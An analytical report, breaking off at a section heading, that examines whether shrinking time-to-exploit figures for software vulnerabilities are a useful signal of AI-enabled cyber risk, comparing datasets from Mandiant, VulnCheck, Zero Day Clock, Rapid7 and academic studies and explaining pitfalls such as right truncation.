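# Exploit Speed as a Signal of AI Risk, Compared with Tests for New Capabilities

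## What exploit timing is and why it might reveal AI risk

Exploit timing measures how long attackers take to use a software vulnerability, usually counted from the day it becomes public. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner did not authorise. Researchers have measured these intervals for about two decades, mostly to tell defenders how fast they need to install updates. The recorded intervals have become much shorter. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google's Mandiant* reports that one well-known average, from Google's security firm Mandiant, fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five in 2023.

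AI models can now find and exploit vulnerabilities with little human help, so some writers treat the shrinking time to exploit as a sign of how much AI helps attackers. For example, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) relays a developer's account of AI agents that needed only a rumour of a flaw to find it. The established way to judge a model's danger is a capability test, in which evaluators give the model a task, such as breaking into a practice network, and record whether it succeeds. The two methods can give different results. A model might pass no new test but still cut the time criminals need from days to hours. Attacks might also get no faster even after a model surprises evaluators by passing a new test.

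### The life of one vulnerability

Take an invented vulnerability in a file-sharing program that many companies run on their own servers. On 10 January an independent researcher discovers the flaw, and on 14 January the researcher reports it to the vendor, the company that makes the program. The vendor releases a patch, meaning a corrected version, on 3 March. On 5 March it publishes an advisory, and the flaw gets a public record with a CVE number, the standard identifier for vulnerabilities. That is disclosure, the moment the vulnerability becomes public. (Many vendors publish patch and advisory together; the two-day gap keeps them apart for the example.)

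On 9 March someone posts an exploit, a working way to use the flaw, on a public website. On 12 March a criminal group uses it against a company that had not agreed to be tested, which is called exploitation in the wild. On 20 March the US cybersecurity agency CISA adds the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. Another company that runs the program doesn't install the patch until 16 April, so its server stays vulnerable for five weeks after the attacks began.

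Disclosure matters because it informs attackers and defenders at the same time. In 2012, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş identified 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before disclosure, and found that the volume of attacks rose by up to five orders of magnitude after disclosure. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite that result in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026), which tries to reconstruct such timelines from open records.

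Real vulnerabilities rarely have such a complete timeline. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, who work at Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, gathered 3,758 vulnerabilities with some evidence of exploitation. They could date disclosure for 98% of them but a patch for only 15.7%, and they could not find the date of the report to the vendor for any of them. The last step, installation, happens separately inside each organisation and leaves no public record, though surveys give some idea of how long it takes. In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), the median time that organisations took to deal fully with a vulnerability from CISA's catalogue was 43 days, up from 32 the year before.

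### What "time to exploit" can mean

The phrase "time to exploit" sounds like one quantity, but analysts attach it to several. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy start the clock at the earliest sign that anyone knew of the flaw, and keep a separate measure, "disclosure to exploit", for the wait after publication. Mandiant's average runs from the patch, as Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* describes it. For the file-sharing flaw the choices come out like this:

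| Clock starts | Clock stops | Days | Where the measure appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery, 10 January | First attack, 12 March | 61 | "Time to exploit" in Bonhomme and Dulaunoy |
| Patch, 3 March | First attack, 12 March | 9 | Mandiant's time to exploit |
| Disclosure, 5 March | First attack, 12 March | 7 | "Disclosure to exploit" in Bonhomme and Dulaunoy |
| Disclosure, 5 March | Public exploit code, 9 March | 4 | "Disclosure to public exploit" in Bonhomme and Dulaunoy |
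| Disclosure, 5 March | KEV listing, 20 March | 15 | Datasets that use the listing date for the attack |

An analyst could truthfully report anything from 4 to 61 days. Comparing an old figure from one row with a new figure from another can show a large drop even if attackers have not changed their behavior.

The dates in the last two rows are not necessarily when attacks began. Security researchers publish a lot of exploit code, and much of it is never used against a victim. When Bonhomme and Dulaunoy traced their first results back to the source records, they found that 40% of their exploitation dates were really the dates on which somebody had published exploit code. Correcting the error reduced the number of vulnerabilities that seemed to have been attacked before disclosure from 458 to 86. A KEV listing date can be too late, because somebody has to notice an attack before a catalogue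 can record it. Exploitation began no later than the listing date, but it may have begun days or years earlier. Nearly two thirds of the exploitation dates in Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's final data are listing dates.

The terms zero-day and n-day are similarly ambiguous. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, defines a zero-day as a vulnerability that attackers first exploit on or before the day it becomes public, and an n-day as one they first exploit afterwards. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, a May 2025 assessment from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), instead defines a zero-day as a flaw with no fix available. Mandiant also classifies by patch, and counted 97 of the 138 exploited vulnerabilities in its 2023 data as zero-days, according to *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*, a post on Google's security forum by matthewnichols (2024).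 If the criminals in the example had first exploited the flaw on 4 March, a day after the patch and a day before the advisory, it would be a zero-day by Mosk's definition and an n-day by Mandiant's. This report uses Mosk's definitions, except where a dataset classifies by patch.

### Faster, new, or newly within reach

Three more terms describe what AI might change. Time compression means speeding up a task that people could already do. For example, a ransomware gang member who used to spend a day reading new vulnerability records to find the ones worth attention might get the same shortlist from a model in ten minutes.

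A novel capability is the ability to do a task that neither earlier AI systems nor the people using them could do at all. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network, which no earlier model had done.

Uplift is how much more a person or group achieves with AI than with the tools available without it. If two beginners attempt the same security exercise, and the one with a model finishes while the one with only a search engine gives up, the difference is uplift. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "capability uplift", which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which lets attackers work faster and at larger scale.

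Whether an AI result counts as a speedup or a new capability depends on the point of comparison. The institute's 32-step exercise would take people around 20 hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerated Cyber-Attacks Aren’t New, But They Are Faster*, but finishing it was new for AI systems. An expert who gave the model the same job would only save time, while a beginner might be able to do something they couldn't do before.

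### The case for watching speed

People who favour timing as a signal start from the observation that attackers mostly repeat methods that work. Verizon examined cases in which attackers had used AI to develop malware and found that, in the typical case, 55 existing malware examples performed the same function. Fewer than 2.5% of the cases involved a technique with one known example or none. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag et al., 2025) reported that the attackers OpenAI had caught "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and had gained no novel offensive capability from the company's models. The NCSC expected much the same through 2027, judging that the time between a vulnerability's disclosure and its exploitation had already shrunk to days and that AI would almost certainly shrink it further.

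If that picture is right, the first effect of AI will be that attackers do the same work sooner. However, all three sources rest on evidence from before Mythos Preview. Verizon's data end in November 2025, and the other two sources are older. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a 2026 commentary on the model's announcement from the Washington think tank CSIS, still described the shift as "a change in timelines, not in type". That view rested partly on Anthropic having kept the model from general release, which leaves open what happens when attackers get a model as strong.

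A test that records only whether an attack succeeds can miss a change in speed that matters to defenders. Suppose a skilled team needs ten days to turn a newly disclosed vulnerability into a working exploit, and AI cuts this to one. The team passes the test both times, but a company that installs patches within five days was safe from this team before and is exposed now. Rodriguez and colleagues made a related criticism of the scores and success rates that evaluators usually report, which give little idea of the resources an attack would require. They proposed recording how long a model takes compared with a human or a conventional tool, how reliably it succeeds, and how easily it can repeat the task on other targets. Capability tests can therefore measure speed, and the criticism applies only to those that record just a pass or a fail.

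Field data also have the advantage of recording what attackers do, while a laboratory result shows what a model could do if someone chose to use it. Mosk's study illustrates how much the two can differ. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group of large US firms for defensive work, under the name Project Glasswing, and those firms more than doubled their vulnerability disclosures relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms without access. The share of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, and the number exploited did not change, even though the new public information might have led to more attacks. No one could have predicted this from the model's test scores. However, the result concerns defenders with a strong model, so we can learn little from it about how fast attackers would move with one.

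### The case for capability tests

Mythos Preview is also the best argument for capability tests. The UK institute found that it solved 73% of a set of expert-level hacking exercises, none of which any model could solve a year earlier. The institute got this result while access was still restricted and criminals had no ordinary way to use the model. Exploit timing could not have given the same warning, because it can be measured only after someone has noticed an attack.

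Tests also isolate the effect of the model. When the institute ran different models through its simulated network attack, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, completed 16. The exercise stayed the same, so the difference reflects the models. In the field, the number of attackers, the quality of detection, the habits of the people who maintain catalogues, and the kinds of software under attack all change at the same time as the models. But the tests are less realistic, because the institute's practice networks had no active defenders. Even there, Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in only three of ten attempts. The institute declined to conclude that it would do as well against a hardened, closely monitored company.

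Time to exploit also covers only some attacks. According to Verizon, 31% of breaches began with the exploitation of a vulnerability, the most common way in. The rest began in other ways, such as phishing and stolen passwords, which time to exploit doesn't measure. Nor does it measure what attackers do after getting inside, where some of the more worrying changes seem to be. *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Over that year, the attackers shifted from using AI to get into networks towards using it inside them, where it performed tasks for people who lacked the skill to do them.

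This complicates the claim that AI only makes old methods faster. The least skilled actors in Anthropic's data used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so the number of techniques is now a poor guide to who is dangerous. By that measure, one state-sponsored espionage operation looked like the work of a middling attacker, but AI had run most of it, with human input at only a few key moments, and Anthropic gave it the maximum risk score. Anthropic sees only the misuse it catches. It also supplied some of these results to Verizon, so the more reassuring figure of 55 existing examples is not fully independent of the findings here. The two are compatible, because an attacker can use only familiar techniques and still carry out an attack that was previously beyond their ability.

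### Three questions for the evidence

A trend line can misleadingly show the interval between disclosure and exploitation shrinking, even when every date is correct. In early December 2026, a vulnerability disclosed in October can show an interval of about two months at most, because any slower attack on it hasn't happened yet. This effect, called right truncation, makes the most recently disclosed vulnerabilities look as if they are exploited faster. One remedy is to include only vulnerabilities that have been public for at least a set period, such as 30 days, and calculate the share that attackers exploited within that many days of disclosure.

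Sources differ on how firmly they attribute the shrinking interval to AI. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) states that AI is cutting the window for defence from months to hours. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) also attributes a measurable change of pace to AI. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a critique of European software-security law, relies heavily on the collapse in exploit times but cautions that its dataset "does not prove AI caused the tempo collapse". Mandiant's average time to exploit had already fallen to five days in 2023, three years before Mythos Preview.

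Another question is whether the interval gives earlier or better warning than a capability test. Even a signal available only after attacks might be useful if tests repeatedly warn of things attackers never do, or miss a change in speed that attackers are already using. The interval would have to give defenders or developers information they could act on and did not already have from testing the model.

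## The exploit-timing datasets and their figures

Figures published in 2026 for the time to exploit range from −7 to 298 days. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives Mandiant's estimated average for 2025 as −7 days. Zero Day Clock, a public website that tracks the interval, gives a median of zero for vulnerabilities from the same year in its *Methodology*. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports a median of 80 days in the catalogue of VulnCheck, a firm that sells data on exploits. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found a median of 298 days among vulnerabilities whose exploitation dates fell after disclosure.

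Most of the disagreement comes from method. Besides measuring the time between different events, the analysts include different vulnerabilities and use different averages. The choice of average alone can make a large difference. In a study that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite, Householder and colleagues examined 3,164 vulnerabilities with public exploit code. The median time until someone published the code was two days, but the mean was 91 days, because a minority of very late exploits raised the mean and barely affected the median.

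### Counting from the patch

Mandiant's average time to exploit was 63 days in 2018–19, 44 in 2020 and early 2021, 32 in 2021–22 and five in 2023. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds figures of −1 day for 2024 and an estimated −7 for 2025.

Sources differ on whether the series measures time-to-exploit from public disclosure or from the patch. SoS-VO's *Time-To-Exploit*, a web summary of the 2021–22 analysis, describes the average as time before or after public disclosure. Mandiant's own publications indicate that it starts from the patch. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020), the company's study of 2018 and 2019, measured from the day a patch became available to the first reported attack, and Kutscher explains the −7 days as exploitation before the release of a patch. The choice makes no difference for many vulnerabilities,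 since vendors released the patch on the day of disclosure in 59% of the 2018–19 cases. However, the average gap between disclosure and patch was about nine days, longer than Mandiant's average time-to-exploit for 2023.

The average can fall below zero because an attack before the patch counts as a negative number of days. Suppose attackers exploit ten vulnerabilities in one year, six of them ten days before the patch and four of them 40 days after it. The average is ten days. If they exploit another ten the next year with the same timings, but eight before the patch and two after, the average falls to zero, although nobody has become faster at exploiting a patched vulnerability.

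By Mandiant's patch-based definition, the share of zero-days in its data rose from 58% in the 2018–19 set to 62% in the 2021–22 set and 70% in the 2023 set. This rise is bad for defenders, who can't install a patch that doesn't exist. It might mean that attackers are finding more flaws for themselves, or that defenders are catching more of these attacks. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*, an article on the 2023 analysis, raises the second possibility. For this reason, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy report a separate median for each of the two groups rather than averaging them together.

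Vulnerabilities first exploited after a patch give a better idea of whether attackers sped up. Metrick and colleagues found that attackers first exploited 42% of their 60 vulnerabilities after a patch, including 12% within a week and another 15% within a month. That is about 29% of the post-patch group within a week and 64% within a month. For 2023, CPO Magazine gives 29% and 56%. The samples are small, at about 25 and 41 vulnerabilities, but they show no sign that attackers were quicker in the first month.

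The change was in the slow cases. In earlier years, at least a quarter of the patched vulnerabilities went more than six months before anyone saw an attack, but only two did in the 2023 data. Part of this difference comes from how Mandiant chose the vulnerabilities. The 2018–19 study included any vulnerability that attackers exploited in that period, including two with CVE numbers from 2010 and 2012 that were first known to be exploited in 2019. The 2023 analysis covered only vulnerabilities disclosed in 2023, and Mandiant published it in October 2024, so it could not contain an interval much longer than 21 months. If the 63-day average comes from the same data as the 2018–19 study, a few very old vulnerabilities could account for much of it.

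Mandiant also removed outliers. prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks* reports that the 2023 average of five days excludes 15 vulnerabilities with unusually long waits, and that including them raises it to 47 days. To raise the average for 138 vulnerabilities that far, the 15 would have to average more than a year each, yet the same article says that only two of them exceeded six months. The 47-day average may therefore describe a narrower group, such as patched vulnerabilities alone. The drop from 32 days to five is a fair comparison only if Mandiant treated outliers the same way in both periods.

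Late reporting, by contrast, can make exploitation look slower than it was. Metrick and colleagues called their figures conservative because attacks often begin before anyone reports them. Some dates in the 2023 analysis are also estimates, because Mandiant sometimes knew only the month or quarter of the first attack.

### Grouping by year of disclosure

The Zero Day Clock measures the time from when the US National Vulnerability Database publishes a CVE record to the earliest exploitation date in the Clock's sources, mainly CISA's KEV catalogue and VulnCheck's larger one. It counts only vulnerabilities in those catalogues, about 1.5% of all CVEs.

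CISA opened its catalogue in November 2021, so its listing dates are poor evidence of when attacks on older vulnerabilities began. For vulnerabilities from before 2022, the Zero Day Clock therefore also uses dates from a VulnCheck database of exploit code. These dates probably shorten the older intervals, so they don't explain the downward trend. An earlier version of the Clock covered every CVE with a known exploit, and in any year the interval could end when exploit code appeared on the software-sharing site GitHub. Figures from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

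The site's operators apply five cleaning rules before they calculate anything:

- They discard exploitation dates before 2010, which are database defaults.
- They discard intervals below −180 days, which usually come from CVE numbers assigned long after the event.
- They use the year in the CVE number to group vulnerabilities, because the database sometimes gives old records new publication dates.
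- They record an interval of zero when a catalogue gives only a day for exploitation and it is the day of publication.
- They leave out vulnerabilities from before 2018, when no catalogue tracked exploitation systematically.

The results below are as of an audit on 11 May 2026. The trimmed mean leaves out the longest 5% and shortest 5% of intervals.

| CVE year | Exploited by publication day | Median, days | Trimmed mean, days | Vulnerabilities |
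|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 19% | 771 | 830 | 273 |
| 2019 | 22% | 485 | 613 | 295 |
| 2020 | 23% | 231 | 487 | 359 |
| 2021 | 31% | 68 | 304 | 486 |
| 2022 | 34% | 68 | 263 | 450 |
| 2023 | 42% | 5.3 | 127 | 505 |
| 2024 | 48% | 0.5 | 53 | 620 |
| 2025 | 54% | 0.0 | 21 | 483 |
| 2026 | 68% | 0.0 | 2.4 | 44 |

A median of zero means that at least half of the vulnerabilities in that row have an exploitation date on or before publication day, so it does not show that the defenders' window has closed entirely. That share rose from 48% for 2024 to 54% for 2025, but the number of such vulnerabilities fell from roughly 298 to 261. The share rose only because the total fell faster, and the 2025 total will grow as attackers exploit more of that year's vulnerabilities. This problem is called right truncation.

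The longer trend is harder to dismiss. About 52 vulnerabilities from 2018 were recorded as exploited on or before the day they were published, compared with about 212 from 2023. Later attacks can't reduce either number. But the catalogues became more thorough over those years, so some of the increase may come from better records.

The 2026 row is too incomplete to support a conclusion. It lists 44 vulnerabilities, about 30 of which have exploitation dates on or before the day they were published. VulnCheck added 116 such vulnerabilities to its own catalogue in the first half of the year. The audit took place seven weeks before the end of June, but that explains only part of the gap.

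The site also fits a curve to the yearly medians and extends it into the future. Zero Day Clock gives the formula as

TTE(year) = a · e^(−b · (year − 2018))

where TTE is the time to exploit, a is the modelled median for 2018, and b sets how quickly it shrinks. Fitting this curve to the medians in the table gives a value for a of about 795 days and for b of about 0.62, so the modelled interval falls by almost half each year. The fit looks excellent by the usual measure, with an R² of about 0.99, where 1 would be perfect. But the enormous medians of the first three years dominate that score. For 2023 the curve gives about 36 days, when the actual median was 5.3, and for 2025 it gives about ten days instead of zero. An exponential curve also never reaches zero, and the median already has. Extending the curve therefore tells us very little about what attackers will do next.

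### Grouping by date of listing

VulnCheck's catalogue supplies many of the Zero Day Clock's dates, but VulnCheck's own median for 2025 is 120 days. The firm groups vulnerabilities by the year they joined its list. If a vulnerability was published in 2019 and evidence of exploitation first appears in 2025, VulnCheck counts it in 2025 with an interval of about six years, while the Zero Day Clock counts it in 2019.

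The two datasets contain almost the same number of very fast cases. VulnCheck added 884 vulnerabilities in 2025, of which 256 had evidence of exploitation by publication day. The Zero Day Clock's 2025 row has about 261. These cases make up 29% of VulnCheck's total but 54% of the Clock's, because VulnCheck's total includes hundreds of older vulnerabilities.

In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added 495 vulnerabilities. Garrity, a researcher at the firm, reports results that seem to conflict. The median interval fell from 120 days to 80, which suggests that attackers got faster. The share exploited by publication day fell from 28.93% to 23.43%, which suggests the opposite. The number that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication hardly changed. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives the counts behind these figures, which make it possible to see what happened:

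| Time from CVE publication to evidence of exploitation | Added in 2025 | Added in first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before publication day | 256 (29.0%) | 116 (23.4%) |
| 1–31 days | 80 (9.0%) | 75 (15.2%) |
| 32–365 days | 228 (25.8%) | 156 (31.5%) |
| 1–2 years | 92 (10.4%) | 56 (11.3%) |
| 2–4 years | 117 (13.2%) | 37 (7.5%) |
| More than 4 years | 111 (12.6%) | 55 (11.1%) |

The share of vulnerabilities exploited within 31 days, including those exploited by publication day, was 38% in 2025 and 39% in the first half of 2026. The share more than two years old changed more, falling from 26% of additions to 19%. Fewer long intervals mean a lower median, so the median can drop by 40 days even when the fastest attacks are no more common. The cause could be that attackers exploited fewer old vulnerabilities or that fewer people reported such attacks.

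The table contains one sign of acceleration that Garrity doesn't single out. VulnCheck added 75 vulnerabilities with intervals of 1–31 days in six months, nearly as many as in the whole of 2025. Attackers may have become quicker to use newly published vulnerabilities, but a vulnerability also moves from the top row to the second if someone publishes its CVE record a few days earlier, even if the attack date stays the same. Adding the two rows avoids this problem and shows a much smaller increase, from an average of 168 vulnerabilities per half-year in 2025 to 191 in the latest six months.

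Garrity also grouped vulnerabilities by publication date, which allows a fairer comparison. Roughly 200 of those published in the first half of 2026 had evidence of exploitation within 31 days, compared with 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. The earlier figures must also cover half-years, since VulnCheck added 336 vulnerabilities with intervals that short in all of 2025. The 2026 count will rise a little, because vulnerabilities published in late June had not been public for 31 days when the half-year ended.

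Meanwhile the number of published CVEs rose by 45% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. A newly published vulnerability was therefore less likely to be attacked within a month. But a dangerous vulnerability may be no safer than before. If AI tools are finding many minor flaws, the percentage that attackers exploit will fall even if they exploit the serious ones as quickly as ever.

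VulnCheck's earlier results show why a single change is weak evidence of a trend. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) reported that the share exploited by publication day had risen from 23.6% in 2024 to 28.96% in 2025. Six months later, the share had returned to its 2024 level. Garrity told the magazine that some of these vulnerabilities were not true zero-days, because vendors had described them in public advisories before attackers exploited them. The CVE records appeared only after the exploitation.

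The catalogue also depends on who contributes to it. In the first half of 2026, 79 sources were each the first to report exploitation of at least one vulnerability, and the security firm Patchstack was first for 70 vulnerabilities. A third of the additions were in content management systems, which people use to build and run websites, and many of those were in WordPress plugins. Garrity links the growth in exploited CVEs since 2024 to three companies that began assigning many more CVE numbers to vulnerabilities in WordPress plugins. Such a change can alter the median even if attackers' speed stays the same.

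### Vulnerabilities that AI found

Garrity also checked whether attackers were exploiting the vulnerabilities that AI tools had helped discover. He combined his own list of Anthropic's discoveries with a list from a Berkeley research project, for a total of 1,061 vulnerabilities. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. Garrity compares this with an overall rate of 1.4% and concludes that AI-found vulnerabilities are no more likely than others to be exploited.

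That comparison is weak because the two percentages measure different things. The 1.4% is the number of vulnerabilities added to the catalogue in six months divided by the number of CVEs published in the same period. Many of the added vulnerabilities were years old, so the 1.4% is not the share of newly published vulnerabilities that attackers exploited. The 1.3% comes from tracking a specific group of vulnerabilities, most of which may not have been public for long. It is also based on only 14 cases, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%.

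Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing. Garrity could trace 126 of them to published CVEs, and attackers had exploited one of those. He concludes that the evidence so far does not justify the alarm about AI-assisted discovery, though that might change as strong models become widely available. These numbers concern how AI finds vulnerabilities, so they don't show whether attackers used AI to exploit the 14 or how long the attackers took.

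### Looking only at severe vulnerabilities

The security company Rapid7 gets much shorter intervals by counting fewer vulnerabilities. Its *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) covers newly disclosed vulnerabilities that score at least 7 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale, and measures the time from publication to listing in CISA's catalogue. The median fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 in 2025, and the mean fell from 61.0 days to 28.5.

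CISA's catalogue is much smaller than VulnCheck's. Of the 61 vulnerabilities that VulnCheck saw attackers use against its decoy servers in the first half of 2026, CISA had listed only 12. Rapid7's interval also includes CISA's delay in listing vulnerabilities, so the median would fall if CISA's staff worked faster in 2025 than in 2024.

Rapid7 (2026) also reports that the number of these severe vulnerabilities with confirmed exploitation rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025. Its longer series starts with just seven in 2022, which is hard to reconcile with the company's earlier work. Rapid7 (2023) studied 50 notable vulnerabilities from 2022 and found that attackers had exploited 56% within seven days of disclosure. That is 28 vulnerabilities, four times the newer series' count for the whole year. Some of the 28 may fall outside the newer definition, but how Rapid7 counts probably explains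 much of the growth from seven to 146.

The same 2022 study found a median time to exploit of one day. The increase to five days in Rapid7's 2025 figures does not show that attackers slowed down. Rapid7 chose the 50 vulnerabilities in the 2022 study because they were prominent, and attackers tend to exploit prominent vulnerabilities quickly.

Rapid7's more recent exploitation times are shorter still. Townsend (2026), in *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*, reports that attackers exploited high-severity vulnerabilities within three days on average in the third quarter of 2026, and that AI appeared in 8% of the incidents Rapid7 tracked. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports that 71% of exploitation in Rapid7's data began within a week of disclosure. If Rapid7 included only vulnerabilities disclosed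 during that quarter, the three-day average leaves out attacks that took longer than a few months, and comparing it with the 28.5-day mean for 2025 would exaggerate the change.

### Measurements from outside the security industry

*Longitudinal Vulnerability Lifecycle Analysis* (Albedah, Gashi and Howe, 2026), from City, University of London, covers a much longer period, with more than 278,000 vulnerabilities from 1999 to 2025. The researchers compared the dates when exploits and patches became available, and found that the exploit came first in 75.8% of these comparisons. The attackers' lead became statistically significant after 2015 and averaged 147.9 days for 2020–2024.

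Albedah and colleagues also found that vendors had a patch ready by disclosure day for 87% of the vulnerabilities they patched. This is consistent with the attackers' success because most vulnerabilities never have an exploit. A vendor can patch nearly all its vulnerabilities on time and still be slower than attackers on most of those that do.

This supports the idea that attackers have an advantage and that it has grown. It gives less support to the idea of a general shift towards exploitation before disclosure. The share exploited before disclosure fell from 91% to 40% for SQL injection and from 93% to 35% for cross-site scripting, both common types of website flaw. The Zero Day Clock's figures, in contrast, show a growing share of vulnerabilities exploited by publication day. The difference may come from the kinds of software in each dataset, or from counting the existence of an exploit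 as an attack. Albedah and colleagues stress the limitations of public datasets.

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy get the longest interval, despite relying on many of the same public catalogues. Their median of 298 days covers 2,389 vulnerabilities from all years and excludes those with exploitation dates before disclosure. The middle half of the intervals runs from 28 days to about three and a half years. They removed dates on which a catalogue had added a large backlog at once, but most of the remaining dates are still catalogue listings, which lag behind the attacks. For the 69 vulnerabilities with exploitation dates before disclosure, the median was 4.3 days before disclosure.

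### The figures side by side

| Dataset | Clock starts | Clock stops | Vulnerabilities included | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Patch | First known attack | Those its analysts track as exploited | Mean of 63 days in 2018–19, 5 in 2023, about −7 in 2025 |
| Zero Day Clock | CVE publication | Earliest catalogue date, or exploit code for older vulnerabilities | Exploited vulnerabilities, by CVE year | Median of 771 days for 2018, 0 for 2025 |
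| Garrity, by listing date | CVE publication | Earliest evidence of exploitation | All additions to VulnCheck's catalogue, of any age | Median of 120 days in 2025, 80 in first half of 2026 |
| Garrity, by publication date | CVE publication | Earliest evidence of exploitation | Those published in the same half-year | 194 exploited within 31 days in 2025, about 200 in 2026 |
| Rapid7 | CVE publication | CISA listing | Newly disclosed, severity 7 or higher | Median of 8.5 days in 2024, 5.0 in 2025 |
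| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | Disclosure | Earliest evidence of exploitation, usually a listing | Those exploited after disclosure, all years | Median of 298 days |
| Albedah and colleagues | Exploit available | Patch available | Those where exploit and patch dates can be compared | Attackers ahead by 147.9 days on average, 2020–2024 |

The datasets also differ greatly in size. Google counted 127 exploited vulnerabilities for 2025 in its September 2026 analysis (Greig, 2026, in *Google*), while VulnCheck added 884 to its catalogue that year. A company that wants to know how soon attackers might target its WordPress plugins would learn more from VulnCheck's data. Mandiant's average is more relevant to an organisation that expects attacks from the espionage groups and criminal gangs that Mandiant investigates.

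Several of the datasets share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The Zero Day Clock takes dates from CISA and VulnCheck, Rapid7's interval ends with a CISA listing, and Bonhomme and Dulaunoy also use CISA's catalogue. If CISA starts listing vulnerabilities sooner, all of these intervals could shrink.

Mandiant, VulnCheck and Rapid7 also sell security products or services, and alarming figures help sell them. Rapid7 announced its 2025 results with the claim that "the predictive window has collapsed", and in its report it tells security chiefs to reduce their exposure before attackers arrive. But firms with a commercial interest in alarm don't always encourage it. Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells early warnings about exploitation, described AI-assisted discovery as overhyped.

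Garrity's 31-day count is the most useful of these measures for judging whether attackers have become faster, because it compares vulnerabilities published in similar periods and gives almost all of them the same amount of time to come under attack. It showed little change through June 2026, but that was less than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The count also doesn't distinguish an attack on the first day from one on the thirtieth, so it would have stayed the same even if attackers had cut their typical time from three weeks to two days.

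## How measured intervals can shrink when attackers are no faster

The measured interval can shrink while attackers work at the same speed. One of several causes is right truncation, which means that recent data omit attacks that haven't happened yet. It affects most exploit-timing figures because they come from catalogues that list only vulnerabilities attackers have already exploited.

### The same attackers at two dates

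Suppose attackers' habits never change. Of the vulnerabilities disclosed on 1 November 2020, they will eventually exploit 100: 30 by disclosure day, 15 more by day 30, another 15 by day 365, and 40 later. They will exploit the same number, on the same schedule, of those disclosed on 1 November 2026. On 1 December 2026, an analyst compares the two groups and finds all 100 from 2020 but only 45 from 2026, because attackers haven't exploited the other 55 yet.

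For 2020, the analyst reports that attackers exploited 30% of the vulnerabilities by disclosure day and that the median interval is between 30 and 365 days. For 2026, the same 30 vulnerabilities make up 67% of the visible cases, so the median is zero. The table also shows the results after one year and assumes, for simplicity, that the attacks in the four groups came on days 0, 15, 200 and 1,000.

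| When the analyst looks | Visible cases | Exploited by disclosure day | Median, days | Mean, days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 30 days | 45 | 67% | 0 | 5 |
| After 365 days | 60 | 50% | 7.5 | 54 |
| After all the attacks | 100 | 30% | 200 | 432 |

An analyst who compared an old cohort, a year-old cohort and a new one on the same day would see the mean time from disclosure to attack fall from 432 days to 54 and then to five. Counting only attacks within 30 days of disclosure avoids this, and gives 45 attacks for each of the two older cohorts. But this count omits slower attacks, and the analyst has to wait until every vulnerability in the cohort has been public for 30 days.

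The general rule is short. Let F(t) be the share of eventually exploited vulnerabilities that attackers exploit within t days of disclosure. An analyst who looks after c days sees the share

F(t) / F(c)

instead of F(t). In the example, F(0) is 0.30 and F(30) is 0.45, which gives 0.67. The error disappears only when F(c) is close to 1, and that takes years. More than a third of the vulnerabilities in VulnCheck's *2026 State of Exploitation* (2026), which covers those first seen exploited in 2025, had already been public for over a year.

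Truncation can therefore distort comparisons between fairly old cohorts too. The Zero Day Clock's median for 2018 is 771 days, so about 137 of that year's 273 vulnerabilities have exploitation dates within 771 days of publication. About 52 have dates on or before publication day. If the site had stopped counting after 771 days, the share exploited by publication day would be 38% instead of 19%. The share for 2023 is 42%, and that year's vulnerabilities had been public for only about two to three and a half years at the time of the calculation. With equal follow-up, the 2018 share would be between 19% and 38%, so truncation could explain much of the apparent doubling, but it can't explain why the number of vulnerabilities exploited by publication day roughly quadrupled.

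Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories* acknowledges this problem, listing among the limitations that incomplete observation biases recent values downward. People who reuse the figures don't necessarily repeat the warning. *Certifying Ghosts* presents the yearly medians as evidence that a point-in-time security certificate no longer means much, and adds that Europe's vulnerability database shows the same collapse. But any catalogue of only exploited vulnerabilities will show some collapse in its latest years, so this agreement is weak support.

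### Missing cases and growing numbers

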